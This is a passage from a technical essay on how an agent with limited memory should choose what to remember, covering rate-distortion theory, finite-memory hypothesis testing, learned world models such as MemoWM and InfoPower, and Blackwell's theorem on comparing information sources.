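The value of storing the comparison depends entirely on the test. If the agent gets only one attempt in total, storing the comparison gives a success rate of 0.5, the same as an empty memory, and X1 is again the best bit to store. If testing a door drains the battery and makes the agent fail with probability r, storing the comparison gives a success rate of 1 − r, which is better than storing X1 only if r is below 0.1.

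### Choosing plans

With the comparison in memory, the agent chooses between two plans: "assume the codes are equal" and "assume they differ". More generally, a memory that the agent writes once and reads later selects one of at most 2^n plans, each of which specifies what to do for every goal and every later observation. The agent can therefore choose a set A of plans and store the number of whichever plan suits its history best. The set's value is

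V(A) = Σ_h p(h) · max over π in A of V(h, π).

Adding plans has diminishing returns even when adding facts doesn't. A new plan helps only after histories where it beats every plan already in the set, and there are fewer such histories when the set is larger. In the vault example, each of the 1,024 plans tries a different code and adds the same small chance of success. Each digit of the code doubles the number of plans, so the last digit adds about as much to the chance of success as the other nine together.

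The greedy guarantee of 63% therefore applies to any memory that the agent writes only once, provided the agent adds plans instead of facts. But the agent has to find the best next plan at every step, and there may be an enormous number of candidates. Greedy choice can also miss the best set. In the two-door example, any sensible first plan succeeds half the time. If the agent starts with "go straight to the door and enter 0", the best second plan is "go straight to the door and enter 1", and the pair scores 0.9. The agent would have reached 1 if it had started with "assume the codes are equal".

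Another natural method is to alternate between improving the writing rule for the current policy and improving the policy for the new writing rule. Fox (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, explains why this can stall. The writing rule and policy can each be the best response to the other even when a different pair would do better, since there is no reason to store information that the policy ignores, or to change the policy to use information that isn't stored. In the two-door example, suppose the agent stores X1 and enters the stored digit at door 1. Changing only the writing rule or only the policy brings no improvement, so the agent stays at 0.9 unless it changes both at once.

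### Rate-distortion theory

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed in 1959, gives the smallest loss an agent can achieve with a given amount of information. Let X be the facts, M the memory, and d(x, m) the loss when the facts are x and the memory is m. The smallest expected loss with R bits is

D(R) = min over p(m | x) of E[d(X, M)], subject to I(X; M) ≤ R.

The writing rule p(m | x) may be random, so the agent can store a blurred version of the facts. Instead of fixing R, we can put a price λ on information and minimise

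E[d(X, M)] + λ · I(X; M).

At a high price the agent keeps little, and at a price near zero it keeps everything that reduces its loss. The best writing rule has the form

p(m | x) = p(m) · e^(−d(x, m)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and λ is the price of a natural unit of information (one bit is about 0.69 of these units). The agent therefore favours memory contents that cause little loss and contents that it uses often anyway.

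Each side of this formula depends on the other, because p(m) is the average of p(m | x) over all x. An alternating algorithm similar to the one for empowerment solves it. It starts with a guess for p(m), calculates p(m | x) from the formula, averages that over x to get a new p(m), and repeats until the probabilities stop changing.

In the two-door example with only one attempt in all, M can hold a guess at each code. A wrong guess for X1 lowers the chance of success by 0.8, because the agent needs that code 80% of the time, and a wrong guess for X2 lowers it by 0.2. With a penalty of about 0.21 on stored information, the best memory holds the correct guess for X1 98% of the time and for X2 72% of the time. It carries 0.85 bits about the first code and 0.15 about the second, one bit in total, and gives a success rate of 0.93.

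That is better than the 0.9 from storing X1, which also takes one bit. But the blurred memory has four possible contents, two guesses for each code, so it needs two binary digits of storage even though it carries only one bit of information. An agent with a single binary digit and a single attempt can't do better than 0.9. If an agent instead has to remember the codes for a thousand corridors in 1,000 binary digits, one for each corridor, it can encode them all together. Shannon's theorem guarantees that its average success can approach 0.93 as the number of corridors grows.

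The gap between information and storage can be much larger. Suppose a machine works normally on 99 days out of 100, and on the remaining day it shows one of 1,024 equally likely fault codes. A perfect record of each day carries only 0.18 bits of information on average, but the memory needs 11 binary digits to distinguish all 1,025 possibilities. A limit on I(X; M) suits an agent that uses energy or another resource for each bit, or that shares a channel with others. An agent with a fixed chip has a stricter limit of 2^n possible memory contents.

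### Planning what to remember at every step

An agent in a changing world has to decide repeatedly what to keep. *Bounded Planning in Passive POMDPs* (Fox and Tishby, 2012) extends rate-distortion theory to this case. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state. Fox and Tishby call it "passive" if the agent's actions affect its costs but not the world, as when someone bets on horses.

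At step t, the world is in state W_t, the agent receives an observation O_t, and it updates its memory from M_{t−1} to M_t. Fox and Tishby limit both the information that passes from the old memory to the new one and the information that passes from the senses to memory. With prices in place of limits, the agent minimises the average over all steps of

E[d(W_t, M_t)] + λ_C I(M_{t−1}, O_t; M_t) + λ_M I(M_{t−1}; M_t | O_t) + λ_S I(O_t; M_t | M_{t−1}).

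The λ_C term covers all the information that enters the new memory. The λ_M term covers what only the old memory could supply, and the λ_S term covers what only the new observation could supply.

The alternating algorithm always finds the best rule for a single step. Fox and Tishby prove this using the convexity of the one-step problem, which means that any local optimum is also the best overall. For a whole sequence, their algorithm works forwards to calculate how memory and world are likely to be related at each step, then backwards to calculate what each memory state will be worth later. It uses both results to improve the rules. The total never gets worse, but the algorithm is only sure to reach a local optimum, where no change to a single step would help. As with Fox's pairs of rules, if today's rule doesn't store something and tomorrow's rule would delete it, changing only one of them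 doesn't help.

Fox and Tishby found much better local optima by starting with high penalties on information and lowering them gradually, using each solution as the starting point for the next. In one simulation, a hidden bit kept its value at each step with probability 0.8, and a sensor read it correctly with the same probability. Over 30 steps, an agent with less memory could keep its error rate down by taking in more from the sensor, and one with a poorer connection to its sensor could compensate by using more memory.

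### Memories with a fixed number of states

A limit on storage requires different mathematics, which statisticians and economists have worked out for a few simple problems. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is either 60% or 40%, both equally likely, and an agent watches an endless series of tosses. With unlimited memory, the agent would eventually be certain which bias the coin has. How often will it be wrong if its memory has only m states?

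Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, found the exact answer for any problem with two hypotheses. Let L be the largest likelihood ratio that a single observation can have, divided by the smallest. For hypotheses that are equally likely at the start, their formula for the lowest long-run error simplifies to

1 / (1 + L^((m−1)/2)).

For the coin, heads favours one hypothesis by 3 to 2 and tails favours the other by the same ratio, so L is 2.25 and the error is 1/(1 + 1.5^(m−1)). The table compares this error with that of an agent that stores the last n tosses in its n bits and chooses the hypothesis favoured by the majority of them.

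| Memory | Error with the last n tosses | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit (2 states) | 40% | 40% |
| 2 bits (4 states) | 40% | 23% |
| 3 bits (8 states) | 35% | 5.5% |
| 4 bits (16 states) | 35% | 0.2% |

The better memory works like a ladder with m rungs. The agent moves up one rung after heads and down one after tails, and it guesses which coin it has from whether it is near the top or the bottom. At either end, it ignores most flips that would move it back, and responds to each with only a small probability δ. To get from the top to the bottom, the agent has to see m − 1 more tails than heads, which rarely happens with a coin that favours heads.

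The smaller δ is, the better, as long as it isn't zero. *Learning in a Small/Big World* analyzes the ladder with three states. For this coin, its formulas give an error of 36.8% when the agent always leaves the end rungs on contrary evidence and 31.6% when it does so one time in ten. The error approaches 30.8% as δ shrinks. At δ = 0, however, an agent that starts on the middle rung gets stuck after the first toss, and its error is 40%. So no rule is optimal, but a small enough δ brings the error as close to 30.8% as one likes.

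Wilson (2003), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, reached the same formula in a model where the agent makes one decision at an unknown time, usually after many signals. The agent on rung i has the same beliefs as someone who remembers i − 1 signals for one hypothesis and m − i for the other, so each step up replaces one remembered signal with its opposite. If there are several kinds of signal, the agent should respond only to the strongest signal on each side.

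The ladder can also make two agents disagree more after seeing the same evidence. In Wilson's example, two agents with four-rung ladders start on rungs 2 and 3. Both see one low signal followed by two high ones. The first drops to rung 1 and will probably stay there, ignoring the high signals. The second drops to rung 2 and then climbs to rung 4. Each ends up more convinced of its original view, although both follow a rule that is close to the best in the long run.

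### Counting, clocks and random numbers

The ladder uses its memory more efficiently than a sufficient statistic does. The final number of heads in 100 tosses fits into seven bits, but an agent that counts as it goes must also keep track of how many tosses it has seen. The two numbers have 5,151 possible combinations, which take 13 bits to store. An agent using the count misidentifies the coin about 2% of the time after 100 tosses, while an agent using a four-bit ladder that runs for long enough misidentifies it 0.2% of the time.

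*Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, a survey by Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), explains the difference. With m states, the error from counting can't shrink faster than exponentially in √m, because counting uses much of the memory to keep track of time. The error of methods that wait for rare, decisive evidence shrinks exponentially in m. But waiting takes many observations, and a real agent may have to act long before the ladder has settled. Berg and colleagues know of no non-trivial problem for which anyone has worked out the full trade-off between memory and the number of observations.

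They also warn against letting the agent use a clock that isn't counted as part of its memory. With such a clock, an agent can distinguish two coins with arbitrarily small error using only three memory states. They call such results absurd, since the clock's reading is itself stored information. A memory budget should therefore include anything the agent consults that changes over time.

Random numbers raise a similar problem, because the ladder needs them to decide when to leave an end rung. *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) shows that for any fixed number of states, there are problems where every deterministic rule with that many states does little better than guessing, while a random rule with two states is almost always right. The saving looks smaller when we fix the problem first. *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (Hellman, 1972)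 proves that for each problem there is some number b such that a deterministic rule with b extra bits beats the best random rule at every memory size. Those b bits are negligible for a large memory but may exceed the entire budget of a small one.

In these problems, the coin flips don't depend on what the agent remembers. *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Managoli and Prabhakaran, 2026) considers an opponent who can see the agent's memory and chooses how each observation is generated, within limits set by the true hypothesis. The paper's upper and lower bounds on the error differ by the effect of a single memory state, so even with such an opponent, we know almost exactly how much each state helps.

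### When an extra state adds nothing

*Learning in a Small/Big World* proves that, in a fixed world, each added memory state strictly lowers the smallest achievable loss. Even so, the best use of that memory may ignore part of the world. Suppose there are three equally likely possibilities and three memory states, and each signal points to the truth half the time and to each of the other two possibilities a quarter of the time. An agent that goes with the latest signal is right 50% of the time. An agent that ignores the third possibility, and uses all three memory states to track the balance of evidence between the first two, can be right up to 53% of the time.

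The result about added states doesn't carry over to a world that changes. Monte and Said (2013), in *The Value of (Bounded) Memory in a Changing World*, consider a world that is either high or low and switches with probability c in each period. The agent receives a signal that is right with probability r. If c is at least r(1 − r), an agent with one bit of memory does as well as one with unlimited memory. For a signal that is right 80% of the time, that threshold is 0.16. Even after a long run of high signals, the agent should then change its mind after one low signal, so only the latest signal matters. Fox and Tishby's simulated bit switches with probability 0.2, so an agent that takes in every sensor reading in full has no use for older ones. Memory helped in their simulation only because the connection to the sensor was limited.

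A third memory state can also be useless when an agent with unlimited memory would do better. With r = 0.8, this happens when c is between about 0.12 and 0.16. Monte and Said show that the best three-state memory then uses only two of its states, at least among memories that treat high and low alike and never move down after a high signal. The middle state would make the agent more cautious, but the harm from responding later to a real change would outweigh that benefit.

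The differences are small. At c = 0.13, their formulas give the agent a payoff in 68.0% of periods with two states, 67.8% if it steps through three and 68.2% if it steps through four. A memory made of whole bits goes straight from two states to four, so it never has three. But an agent that added one state at a time, and stopped when the next state brought no gain, would stay at two and miss the improvement from four.

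### How hard the exact problem is

The small models have neat answers because they involve only two hypotheses or very few memory states. Finding the best contents in general is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

Even a very simple version of the problem is NP-hard. Suppose the agent reads its memory once and then takes a single action, which is either good or bad for a given history. With n bits it can choose among at most 2^n actions, so the task is to pick the 2^n actions that give as many histories as possible at least one good action. This is the maximum coverage problem. A greedy algorithm achieves at least 63% of the best coverage, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that no fast method can guarantee a larger share if, as most researchers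 believe, NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

Michael Littman showed in 1994 that even without memory, acting well over many steps is a hard problem: finding the best fixed action for each observation is NP-hard when different states can look the same. The problem remains the same kind when we add memory because, as Fox points out, we can treat memory as part of the world, with reading as sensing and writing as acting. Fox and Tishby expect their own version, which limits information instead of storage, to have very hard cases too, but they don't prove it.

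These results concern the worst cases, and a particular agent's problem may be much easier. Even when it isn't, it may be possible to show that the agent's memory is close to optimal. A memory of n binary digits cannot beat the rate-distortion limit for n bits, and the alternating algorithm calculates that limit without searching through the writing rules. In the two-door example with a single attempt, the limit is 0.93 and storing X1 gives 0.9, so no other one-bit rule could raise the success rate by more than 0.03.

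## Programs that learn what to keep

An agent can calculate the best contents for its memory only if it knows how likely each history and goal is, and real agents rarely do. Designers therefore usually let a program learn what to keep. They choose a number to raise or lower, called the training target, and the program adjusts its memory to improve it. Most of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward.

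Accurate prediction, the obvious target for a world model, can be a poor target for a small one. With only ten bits of memory, the robot vacuum's model would store the pattern of the fairy lights instead of the number of the dirty room, because it has to predict the lights every second.

### Keeping what affects the value of plans

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that a model should get right only what a planner will use. Many planners judge a policy by its value v(s), the total reward it can expect to collect from state s onwards. They calculate it by repeating the Bellman update

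T_π[v](s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)],

where policy π chooses the action a, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they give the same updates for all of them.

Such a model can be false in other ways. Suppose a robot that drives over a rug reaches the kitchen (value 10) half the time and otherwise gets stuck in the hall (value 0). A model that predicts the robot will always reach the bedroom (value 5) gives the same update, because both averages are 5. This model fails if the planner also needs a second function that gives the bedroom 8 and the other rooms 0, because the true average is 0 and the model's is 8.

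Grimm and colleagues show that each added policy or function can only shrink the set of value-equivalent models, until only the true model is left. In a world with ten states and four actions, a full transition model has 10 × 4 × 9 = 360 free numbers. If the model must be right for three functions under every policy, and none of the functions is a weighted sum of the others, at most 280 numbers remain free, and with ten such functions none do.

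Grimm and colleagues tested the idea by collecting data with random actions, fitting models of limited capacity, planning with each model and trying the plans in the real environment. They compared value-equivalent models with models fitted by maximum likelihood, the standard method, which matches the transition probabilities as closely as possible. In a grid of four rooms and a game of catching a falling ball, the value-equivalent models produced better plans throughout, especially when the models were small. They also did better at balancing a pole on a cart. Maximum likelihood can miss a small model that gets every needed value right, because it doesn't take into account which errors affect the plan. Grimm and colleagues conjecture that the same principle helps explain the success of MuZero, a program that plays board games using a model trained to predict values and good moves.

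In *Deciding What to Model* (2022), Dilip Arumugam and Benjamin Van Roy turned value equivalence into a problem in rate-distortion theory, so that an agent can also decide how much of the world to learn. *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the procedure. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one possible world from its current beliefs, applies the best lossy compression to it, and follows the best policy for the resulting simplified world.

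The survey by Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022), *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, includes a bound on how much reward such an agent loses. If it can acquire R bits about its world, its expected total shortfall over K episodes of H steps is at most

√(ΓKR) + 2K(H + 1)√D(R),

where Γ is a constant and D(R) is the smallest average error achievable with R bits. The error here is the largest squared difference between what the agent could achieve in the true world and in the simplified one. The first term is the price of learning more, and the second is the price of ignoring the rest. With 100 times as many episodes, the first grows tenfold and the second a hundredfold, so a longer-lived agent has reason to learn its world in more detail. But R counts information the agent acquires, which may differ from the binary digits it needs for storage.

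These methods drop whatever has no effect on the values used in training. In the two-door example, if every training target is behind door 1, the code X2 affects no plan and the model can omit it. If someone then names a room behind door 2, the agent has to guess. The robot with the false model of the rug has a similar problem if its owner later asks for a route on which it never gets stuck, because its model omits that risk.

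### Keeping what the agent can influence

Bharadhwaj, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2022), in *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL*, start from control instead. They divide the world into parts the agent's actions affect, parts it can't affect but that influence its reward, and distractions that do neither. Their system, InfoPower, compresses camera images into a small memory Z. It tries to keep as much information about the images as possible, provided that Z also does three things well enough:

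- It lets the model predict the next memory state.
- It lets the model predict the reward.
- It reveals what the agent just did, so that I(A; Z′ | Z) is high, where A is the last action and Z and Z′ are the memory before and after it.

The last condition comes from empowerment but covers only the next step. It favours a robot's joints over a film playing behind the robot, because the robot's commands change only the joints.

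Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested InfoPower on simulated robots with unrelated videos in the background. About a third of the videos showed a similar robot, which moved like the agent's own body but didn't respond to its commands. In one task, a two-legged robot had to stand up. As the video grew from a small window to the whole background, the reward after a million steps fell from 240 to 157 for Dreamer, which learns to reconstruct every pixel. The reward fell from 590 to 485 for a version of Dreamer that learns to tell images apart without reconstructing them, and only from 650 to 624 for InfoPower.

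InfoPower's results varied by 80 to 100 points between runs, so its lead in the easiest condition could be chance. With grey videos of driving cars, which are easier to ignore, its advantage was small, and on one task it scored 787 to a rival's 832. The results support the combination of all three conditions, not control by itself.

Control alone would be a dangerous target. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that a small memory can satisfy it by keeping only the controllable parts of the world. Suppose a boat can reach either of two harbours overnight, and a storm will ruin any cargo in one of them. The boat has 1 bit of control over where it ends up, whether or not it remembers which harbour the storm will hit. A control-only target therefore lets it forget the storm, and it then loses its cargo half the time.

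InfoPower's reward condition and value equivalence would both keep the storm in memory, but only if storms affected the reward during training. Neither target would make a boat trained in calm weather keep the forecast. Like the predator in the maze, a storm that could sink the boat would reduce its empowerment over a long horizon, but a target computed one step ahead may not reflect this.

### Facts that are no longer on the screen

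More recent work studies agents that operate the graphical user interfaces (GUIs) of websites and phones, where a world model predicts the next screen. Most of these models receive only the current screen and the next action, and *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) examines what they lose as a result. For example, if an agent has moved a file, the screen may not show where it went.

The researchers built 800 pairs of sessions from real Android apps. Both sessions in a pair show the same screen and take the same next action, but they differ in a hidden fact, such as the clipboard text, and in the correct result. A model given only the screen has to make the same forecast for both. If it always predicts one outcome, it can't get both sessions right, and if it picks at random, it gets both right at most one time in four.

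Giving the models the complete history fixed only some of their failures, while giving them the hidden fact fixed most. The history contained the fact, but in a form the models could not easily use. The researchers also trained a small network to extract the fact from the history, which greatly improved the predictions. They had to specify four kinds of fact for it to look for: stored objects, clipboard contents, ordered lists and timers.

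### Dividing memory between a model and a plan

An agent with limited memory must also divide it between its world model and the plan that uses the model. In *Memory Allocation in Resource-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Tamborski and Abel (2025) gave an agent 500 units of memory to split between the two. Each unit held either a remembered transition ("in this state, this action led there") or one node of a search tree the agent used to simulate possible futures.

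The agent had to walk along a corridor to one of four goals, worth 0.2 to 0.8, and lost 0.01 for each step. It couldn't look far enough ahead to reach a goal if there was too little room for the plan, and it lacked the transitions to plan with if there was too little room for the model. On average over 20 runs, it did best when it gave the plan and the model about 250 units each.

This even split may depend on how badly the agent chose its memories, since it kept transitions at random. The best possible return of 0.65 implies that the best goal was only 15 steps away. If each of those steps is recorded once and an agent keeps a random half of its records, it has about a 1 in 33,000 chance of keeping the whole path. An agent that recognised the right 15 transitions would need very little memory for its model.

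Tamborski and Abel also tested a network divided into a permanent part, for knowledge that tasks share, and a transient part, for the current task. The network controlled an agent in an endless grid where red and blue objects were worth −1 and 2, and these values swapped every 150,000 steps. The agent earned about 0.2 per step when the two parts were equal and about 0.3 when the permanent part was only 10% of the network. Removing the permanent part entirely did slightly worse than 10%, but the difference was within the margin of error. A much larger network earned about 0.3 however it was divided, so the division mattered only when memory was scarce.

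### Storing what a world model cannot recover

With a good world model, an agent can also record less about each event, because it can work out the predictable parts later. *MemoWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) uses this to compress the memories of agents that work on websites and other screens. It turns each screen into 1,024 codes, each with 64 possible values, which would take 6,144 bits to store in full. A world model then predicts each code from the reconstructed past and the agent's actions.

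MemoWM stores a code if

(chance that the prediction is wrong) × (harm if it is wrong) ≥ λ × (expected bits needed to store it),

and otherwise fills in the most likely value. The harm is the average change in a language model's answers, measured in bits, and λ is the price of storage. Here is how the rule would treat three facts about the robot's flat, with λ = 0.02:

| Fact | Chance of error | Harm | Expected bits | Expected harm | Storage price | Decision |
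|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the hall lamp is on | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | Omit |
| Whether the gas tap is open | 0.05 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.006 | Store |
| Whether someone has moved the sofa | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | Omit |

Recording the gas tap's state takes only 0.29 bits on average because the robot uses short codes for what it expects. The model gives a 95% chance that the tap is closed, so recording that it is closed takes 0.07 bits, while recording that it is open takes 4.3. A rule that stored whatever was hardest to predict would choose the lamp over the gas tap.

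The decision to omit a code depends only on the predictions and on numbers fixed in advance, so the program that reads the memory can repeat the calculation to find out which codes to expect. The memory therefore doesn't need a list of the omitted codes.

Zeng and colleagues compared MemoWM with 12 other memory systems on five sets of questions about long histories. MemoWM answered 42.4% correctly on average, against 39.8% for MemGPT, the most accurate rival. It stored about 6,000 bits per observation, against 13,100 for MIRIX, the most compact rival. On three of the five sets, at least one rival was more accurate but needed more storage.

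Most of the compression came from the 64-value codes rather than the world model. On one set of questions, the codes cut storage from 262,500 bits per observation to 6,200. Using fewer bits for the predictable parts reduced this to 5,600, and omitting the less important parts reduced it to 4,300, with almost no change in accuracy.

A separate test is more informative about how to choose. Zeng and colleagues adjusted several rules until they did equal damage to the answers, then compared the storage each one needed:

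| Rule for choosing what to store | Bits per state |
|---|---|
| Chance of error and harm (MemoWM) | 2,354 |
| Harm, with a fixed chance of error for each code | 2,754 |
| Chance of error, with the same harm for every code | 2,955 |
| Random choice | 3,134 |
| Uncertainty alone | 3,342 |
| Store everything | 3,738 |

Keeping the most uncertain codes worked worse than keeping codes at random. This is good evidence against using surprise alone to decide what to remember, at least on these tasks.

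The world model recovered only 14% of the omitted codes exactly, although by the researchers' measure 97% of the meaning survived. That may be enough to answer a typical question, but Zeng and colleagues warn that the method can introduce false details or lose important evidence. MemoWM also bases its harm estimate on a code's position among the 1,024, regardless of content, so it cannot give extra protection to a screen that shows something unusually important.

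The storage figures leave out the world model. Its 29 million parameters take about 465 million bits at 16 bits each, enough to store 77,000 observations in MemoWM's format. When Zeng and colleagues counted both the model and the stored data, the best model size was about 0.5 million parameters for an agent that had to remember 10,000 transitions, and it rose towards 29 million for agents that ran for much longer. If an agent's memory budget is fixed, a large world model may therefore use up the space it was meant to save.

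### Required, retained and available information

An agent that fails a long task may have forgotten something or simply made a mistake. *Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, September 2026) separates these explanations by distinguishing the information later steps *require*, the information the memory has *retained*, and the information *available* to the agent through its tools. For example, a phone number saved on a locked phone is retained but not available.

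They measure the requirement by grouping histories, much as the ε-transducer does, except that two histories belong together if every allowed continuation of the task calls for the same outputs after both. With N groups, the agent needs log₂ N bits to be sure of success. In their example, an agent has explored a program in one of six ways and now only has to name the file to edit and the date format to use. The six histories lead to four different answers, so the agent needs 2 bits.

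To test whether missing information causes errors, the researchers generated tasks in which they knew what information each step required. In one task, four language models had to store values and recall them later, with access to only half of the values they might need. When the value they needed was missing, the models were right 11% of the time on average. Supplying it raised their accuracy to 100%, so they could do the task and had lacked only the information. Supplying an irrelevant value of the same length instead lowered accuracy to 0%, perhaps because the models reported that value.

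A large enough memory didn't guarantee success. In another task, the agent computed each answer by adding a new number to two of its last 16 answers, and it learned which two only at that step. The memory had room for all 16, but a rule that discarded the least recently used answer scored 41%, because an answer that hadn't been used lately could still be needed. Keeping the last 16 answers scored 93%, and so did the first rule once the researchers restored the answers it had discarded.

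Letting the language model decide what to keep had mixed results. On the store-and-recall task, switching from the least-recently-used rule to self-managed notes raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 66% to 76% and GPT-5.6's from 65% to 75%. It lowered the score of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, from 62% to 44%. The memory's format had a more consistent effect. With the same discarding rule, all four models scored 26 to 33 percentage points higher with a table of labelled values than with free text.

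The evidence from real tasks is weaker. Across 3,592 attempts at software tasks, higher estimated memory demand had no statistically significant link to failure once Mehrotra and colleagues allowed for length and difficulty. They present their measure as a minimum requirement, not a prediction of which attempts will fail, and they could only estimate it in real tasks.

### Why some forgetting is necessary

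Continual learning is the study of systems that never stop training. Its researchers have long worried about "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network that learns a new task overwrites what it learned from earlier ones. A system with a fixed memory that keeps getting new tasks has to forget something eventually, so the useful question is what it should forget. Many researchers have treated any forgetting as a fault, which makes sense if the system has a fixed set of tasks to master.

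A 2025 monograph by Yueyang Liu, Saurabh Kumar and colleagues argues that a system with limited memory should keep "durable knowledge", which stays useful for a long time, and discard the rest. Rice Business Wisdom's *How Does AI Decide What Is Worth Remembering?* describes one of their tests, in which three agents classified handwritten digits while the task kept changing. One agent could keep a million past examples, another could keep 1,000, and the researchers periodically wiped the third agent's network. When old tasks never returned, the agent with 1,000 examples did as well as the one with a million. When tasks did return, even the wiped agent kept up, provided each task lasted long enough for it to relearn.

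Forgetting helped even when the agents had room to store more. Under tighter limits on computation, the agents with larger memories became worse at learning new tasks. One likely reason is that old examples take training time away from new ones. If an agent draws 100 examples at random from a million for each update, and only 1,000 of the million concern the current task, about one update in ten will include a relevant example.

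The result depends on how the world changes, as Monte and Said found for an agent whose old signals go out of date. A task that returns rarely and leaves no time for relearning, such as handling a fire, is a poor one to forget. The digit test included no such task.

### What the designers fixed by hand

In all these systems, a program fills in the details of a choice that people have already narrowed down:

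| Work | Tasks | Reward or measure of success | Budget | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grimm and colleagues | Four rooms, catching a ball, balancing a pole | Each game's reward, and a chosen set of value functions | Capacity of the transition model | Reward earned by the resulting plan |
| Bharadhwaj and colleagues | Moving simulated robots | Task reward, with a fixed minimum for prediction and control | Size of the network's memory | Reward with distracting videos |
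| Tamborski and Abel | A corridor and an endless grid | Values of the goals and objects | 500 units and each way of dividing them | Reward under every division |
| Zeng and colleagues | Questions about past screens | Change in the answers of a fixed language model | 1,024 codes and a limit on the damage | Accuracy and storage on five sets of questions |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | Six kinds of generated task | Exact correct outputs | Number of records available | Accuracy with and without the missing result |
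| Liu, Kumar and colleagues | Changing digit-recognition tasks | Correct classification | 1,000 or a million examples | Performance over a long run |

MemoWM comes closest to choosing what to keep on its own, but its designers estimated the harm of each error beforehand from sample questions and set λ by trying a list of values. Tamborski and Abel describe dividing memory automatically as a problem for future work. After every episode, Arumugam and Van Roy's agent can revise which simplified world it is trying to learn, but someone still has to choose how much error to allow.

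Small changes to these fixed parts can change what the agent should remember. Mehrotra and colleagues call their list of possible histories, future inputs, required outputs and accessible sources a "workload contract". In their example with six histories, the contract requires only a file and a date format, so 2 bits are enough. If it also required the agent to report how it had found the answer, each history would need its own memory state, which would take more than 2 bits.

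## Who decides which states matter

The programs that learn what to keep all start from a reward, a set of test questions or a list of required outputs that people chose. There is an argument that something like this will always be necessary:

1. A fact is useful only relative to a set of goals.
2. Different goals call for different facts. A small memory can't hold them all, so someone has to weight the goals against each other.
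3. Facts about the world don't settle what the weights should be.
4. So someone has to make a judgement of value before anyone can work out what the memory should keep.

In the two-door example, the best bit to store can depend entirely on the weights. Let q be the probability that the target is behind door 1, and suppose the agent goes straight to the door it needs. It succeeds with probability (1 + q)/2 if it has stored X1 and (2 − q)/2 if it has stored X2. The difference is q − 1/2, so X1 is better when q > 1/2 and X2 is better when q < 1/2.

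The agent can estimate q by counting requests. If 80 of the last 100 named a room behind door 1, q is about 0.8. But a goal's weight also depends on how much the goal matters, which the agent can't learn by counting. Suppose the rooms behind door 1 contain stationery, the rooms behind door 2 contain medicine, and fetching medicine matters s times as much as fetching stationery. Storing X1 is still worth 0.4, but storing X2 is now worth 0.1s, so storing X2 is better if s is more than 4. The agent could ask its owner for s, and the answer would be a fact about the owner, but someone would still have had to decide that the agent should serve its owner and not the neighbour who needs the medicine.

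### What can be ranked without goals

Some comparisons don't need weights. Storing X1 is at least as good as storing nothing, whatever the goal, because an agent can always ignore what it knows. The statistician David Blackwell helped to work out which comparisons hold for every goal. He compared "experiments", which are sources of signals whose probabilities depend on the true state. A memory is an experiment in this sense, because its content depends on what the agent has seen.

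A source Q is a *garbling* of a source P if someone who sees only P's signal could imitate Q by adding random noise, so that each signal comes up as often as it would from Q in every state. A smudged photocopy is a garbling of the original page, and a note of X1 that is wrong one time in ten is a garbling of a correct note. According to Blackwell's theorem, which *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates, three conditions are equivalent:

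- Q is a garbling of P.
- Any strategy that someone can carry out with Q, someone can also carry out with P.
- Every decision-maker does at least as well with P as with Q, whatever they believed beforehand and whatever they want.

A garbling can't be better, because someone who has P can add the noise and then do whatever they would have done with Q. The converse, that Q is better for some payoffs if it is not a garbling of P, is harder to prove, and *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) does so with geometry. In the proof, each available action is to name one of Q's possible signals. Each strategy based on P gives a list of how likely each action is in each state. These lists form a convex set, because mixing two strategies at random gives another strategy. Always naming Q's actual signal gives a list outside this set, since otherwise Q would be a garbling of P. Because the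 set is also closed, a flat boundary can separate it from that list, and the numbers that define the boundary serve as payoffs for each action in each state. With those payoffs, someone who has Q earns more than anyone can earn with P.

An agent offered £1 for naming X2 correctly earns £1 if it has stored X2, but only 50p on average if it has stored X1.

The full theorem took several people to prove. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, took the definition of "more informative" from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman and proved that a source is at least as informative as its garblings. He proved the converse only for two states. Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without this restriction. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) still calls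 the resulting order the canonical way to compare how useful sources are.

The order is partial and leaves many pairs unranked. *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) points out that if each of two sources is strictly better than the other for some goal, neither can be a garbling of the other. X1 is better for the eight rooms behind door 1 and X2 for the two rooms behind door 2, so ranking X1 against X2 requires weighting the rooms.

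Blackwell's theorem is even less help when the memory has a fixed size. If any difference among the facts might matter to someone, the theorem never ranks one deterministic writing rule strictly above another when both use all 2^n memory contents. If one memory were a garbling of the other, each content of the better memory would correspond to a single content of the worse one. Both have 2^n contents, so the correspondence would be one to one, and the memories would differ only in their labels. Of the 256 one-bit rules in the two-door example, the two that always store the same digit rank at the bottom. The other 254 form 127 pairs whose members differ only by swapping 0 and 1, and the theorem ranks none of these pairs above any other.

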